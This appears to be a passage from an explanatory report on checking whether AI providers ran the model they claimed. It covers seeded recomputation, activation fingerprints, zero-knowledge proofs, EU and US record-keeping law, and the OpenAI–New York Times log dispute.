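Suppose "30" has a logit of 1.39 and "90" has a logit of 0. At temperature 1, these logits give the probabilities in the earlier example, 0.8 and 0.2. If the seed produces the random numbers 0.20 and 1.90, adding them to the logits gives totals of 1.59 for "30" and 1.90 for "90", so the model writes "90".

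The checker runs the question and the finished answer through her own copy of the model. This gives her the logits for every position in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. She then adds the same random numbers to the logits. If the token with the highest total is the one the provider reported, that position scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the highest total minus the reported token's total. With random numbers of 0.20 and 0.50, the totals would have been 1.59 and 0.50, so a reported "90" would score 1.09.

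Rounding normally changes which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied, so the gaps it causes are tiny. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. She sets the threshold after measuring honest runs on different chips and software, so that ordinary numerical noise stays below it.

In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method could detect almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider had cut the weights to 4 bits each. Detecting a subtler loss of precision took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, a simple average of the scores missed two small faults in one of the models: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Other ways of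 combining the scores worked better on these faults.

The refund answer is only 31 tokens long, so its average score would reveal little about subtle faults, but the score for the single token "90" could be very informative. A score of 0 would mean that the saved weights, input and random draw were enough to produce the wrong number without any fault, while a score of 1.09 would be a good reason to suspect a fault.

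The method requires no extra computation from the provider and costs the checker a few dollars per million tokens. But the checker needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use the method on a closed model only if the provider gives them access. With an open model, customers can already check any vendor by sending requests at temperature zero, which requires no seed. However, a dishonest vendor could run the correct model only for those requests.

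Providers can also save compact fingerprints of the model's internal values as it generates text. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that this method detected a changed model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy in its experiments. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the result for precision, saying that TOPLOC's threshold misses small changes such as quantization. They also point out that a provider could write any text, then run the proper model over it and save matching fingerprints.

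### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof can convince an outsider that a computation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For language models, such proofs have been far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

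Newer systems save time by proving only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) splits a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between parts before learning which parts it must prove. Proving five parts took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. The five always include the first and last parts, so a single false part elsewhere has a 3 in 161 chance, or about 1.9%, of being sampled. A 95% chance of catching it would require 160 independent audits.

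An outsider must choose which sample of the record to check. Otherwise, the provider can keep producing new versions of the record until the sample misses the false part, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2. The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and that version's top token matched the ordinary version's at only about 85% of positions. This prototype also doesn't hide the weights.

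FlashProve-Next, a November 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a way to check closed models as they run in practice. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, number formats and hidden prompts. It records each computation and later proves that a random sample of it was done correctly, allowing for rounding at every step. None of the roughly 3.8 million honest computations in the paper's calibration tests failed the check. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, and an ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. Leading commercial models are far larger, and part of the argument that the faster version of the method doesn't reveal secret information is still missing.

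The design aims to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of an answer's tokens and still pass. A stricter limit of 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation, and it would still allow one changed token in the refund answer, which is only about 3% of it. A proof could therefore show that the right model wrote most of the answer without showing that it wrote "90".

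### Which causes these methods help to exclude

These methods can establish what ran and what the system recorded. Even a perfect proof would show only that particular weights, a particular input and a random draw produced "90 days". It would not show what in the training made that answer likely, or whether the answer would have changed without the old policy in the input. An investigator would still need a counterfactual test, though she could be more confident that she was testing the right system.

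| Method | Training data | Feedback or rewards | Fault in running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log | Could exclude a page missing from a complete list of training files | Could show whether anyone altered the votes after training | Preserves the routing record |
| Signed receipt | No help | No help | Could exclude a change to the text after signing |
| Preserved copies | Can narrow the cause to one stage of training | Can narrow the cause to one stage of training | Makes a replay on sound machines possible |
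| Hardware attestation | No help | No help | Could exclude the wrong software or weights, but not a bug in them |
| Recomputation or proof | No help | No help | Could exclude large errors in the computation |

The first row depends on providers chaining their training records as well as their conversation logs. They could do this by timestamping the file list and the votes when training starts. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a cryptographic certificate for the outcome of training, which is more ambitious, but its benchmarks used synthetic numbers. A proof that the provider trained only on a listed collection could rule out a page that isn't in it.

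Outsiders can't force a provider to adopt any of these measures. *From Models to Services* (2026) found only one defence against dishonest serving that a customer could run alone, the two-sample test of a model's answers. The other defences need the provider's cooperation, whether voluntary or required by law.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the refund customer, who discovered the mistake on day 60, but the shop's AI assistant is very unlikely to count as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the main list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

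These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Zhao points out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply fully and still lack the record an investigator needs.

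Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to find out why something happened. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, generally within 15 days. They must also investigate the incident, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction on changes would protect the evidence needed for a replay. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems begin to apply.

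The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person can show her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect, causation or both are likely, the court must presume what she has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

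These rules take the opposite approach to the English courts, which presumed that Horizon worked. But they settle who wins when there isn't enough evidence, without establishing what caused the output. They also wouldn't help the refund customer, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

Companies might respond to disclosure duties by recording less. The directive only partly guards against this. A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has, so it could not obtain routing logs that the company never kept, although the rule on excessive difficulty might still count against the company. Lawmakers who want companies to disclose records therefore also need to require companies to keep them, as Articles 12 and 19 will do for high-risk systems.

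### American duties and the ChatGPT logs

No general US federal law requires AI companies to report or investigate such incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. The law covers catastrophic risks and models that escape control, not wrong answers given in a shop. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to check a company's explanation.

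Courts can order companies to keep and hand over records once a lawsuit has begun. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, for copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others. This protected evidence, but it also meant keeping conversations that people with no part in the dispute had asked OpenAI to delete.

The parties then argued about which logs OpenAI had to produce. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news organisations asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, the company proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

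The ruling matters to anyone who wants to know how often a model does something, because a search for the plaintiffs' works would have produced examples but no rate. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for Wijk and colleagues had the same limitation. The plaintiffs can estimate a rate from the full sample of 20 million, provided that OpenAI drew it fairly.

OpenAI had objected that handing over unrelated conversations would invade its users' privacy. Judge Stein called the users' interests sincere but thought three safeguards protected them well enough. The sample was a small part of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a court order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the material. These precautions are sensible, though removing names may not be enough to protect the privacy of people who describe their lives in detail.

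In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. In August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). On November 2, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

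A hash-chained log with outside timestamps could have settled part of the argument about deletion. The plaintiffs could have counted the entries whose text was gone and, if the log also recorded each deletion, compared the deletion dates with the date of the court's order. The log would not have helped them discover the search tools, because a log of conversations doesn't list the software a company uses to search those conversations.
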